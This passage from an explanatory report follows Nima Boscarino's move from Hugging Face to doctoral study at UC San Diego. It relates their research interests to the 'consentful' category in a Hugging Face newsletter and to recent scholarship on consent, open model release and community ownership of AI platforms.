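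By June 2024 Boscarino had left Hugging Face and was a PhD student in Communication and Science Studies at UC San Diego, according to Nima Boscarino's GitHub profile. The Science Studies programme dates from 1989 and studies scientific knowledge in its cultural and historical context, according to UC San Diego's *Science Studies*. It brings together the departments of anthropology, communication, history, philosophy and sociology. Students train fully in one of these disciplines and learn to use the perspectives of the others.

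Boscarino's home department is communication, which still listed them as a doctoral student in May 2026, the latest sign of their enrolment. UC San Diego's *Graduate Students* marks seven other people as members of the Science Studies Program but not Boscarino. The list may be incomplete, as several students have no details beyond an email address.

The department gives Boscarino's research interests as "Consent, AI, platform capitalism, community-owned technology, political economy, phenomenology, media studies". Platform capitalism is an economy in which companies profit from owning the digital services that other people rely on to work, trade or communicate. Community-owned technology is technology that its users own and govern. Phenomenology is the philosophical study of experience from the point of view of the person who has it. Boscarino's research may be about what it is like to agree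 to a technology that somebody else controls, but this is a guess from the keywords.

Boscarino has no known paper, talk or announced dissertation topic on these subjects as of December 2026. Doctoral students in this field often publish little before the dissertation. In 2025 they said they were collecting teachers' writing on AI, a project closer to their earlier career in teaching than to most of the department's list.

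### Consent as a label and as a research subject

In the newsletter, "consentful" describes a quality that a project can have. The definition includes people whom a technology affects as well as those who use it, so it covers more than users ticking a consent box. But it does not specify whom a developer must ask, what the developer must explain or whether people can later change their minds.

The consentful category also has no stated role in the process for risky models, and none of the four responses depends on whether the people affected have consented. Gating involves a kind of consent from downloaders, who accept conditions to receive the model, but nobody has to ask the people whose photographs or writing went into the model.

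Scholars have become more doubtful about consent itself. In *Disconsents* (2026), the law professors Daryl Levinson and David Pozen argue that US law has come to rely more on consent as the reasons to distrust it have grown. They point to imbalances of power and information. A job applicant who agrees to an interview with an AI system because the employer offers no other kind has formally consented but had little choice. The same problem could link consent to platform capitalism, since it is hard to refuse when one company owns a service that people need. Boscarino has not published an argument of this kind.

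Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, looks for guidance in the informed consent that researchers must obtain from human subjects. Researchers explain the study, and participants can leave it. With open release, the copies that weaken the Hub's safeguards also make consent hard to withdraw. If a person withdraws permission for their photographs, a developer can delete the files and train a new model, but people who downloaded the old one still have it. The newsletter endorses both open release and consentful work without discussing this conflict.

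Pistilli, the newsletter's second author, later returned to the subject of consent. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) examines how generative AI strains the legal and ethical rules built around consent. Her authorship clearly links the newsletter's category to the later paper. Boscarino has similar interests but has not said that the newsletter led them to the subject. They may have cared about consent before they joined Hugging Face, or come to it for other reasons.

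Their interest in community-owned technology is a larger difference from the newsletter. The regulars wanted "community-based processes", in which users report models, discuss them and propose tags. Hugging Face still owns the Hub and decides whether to disable a model. If users owned it, they could set the removal rules themselves, though they would still disagree about which models are too dangerous to host.
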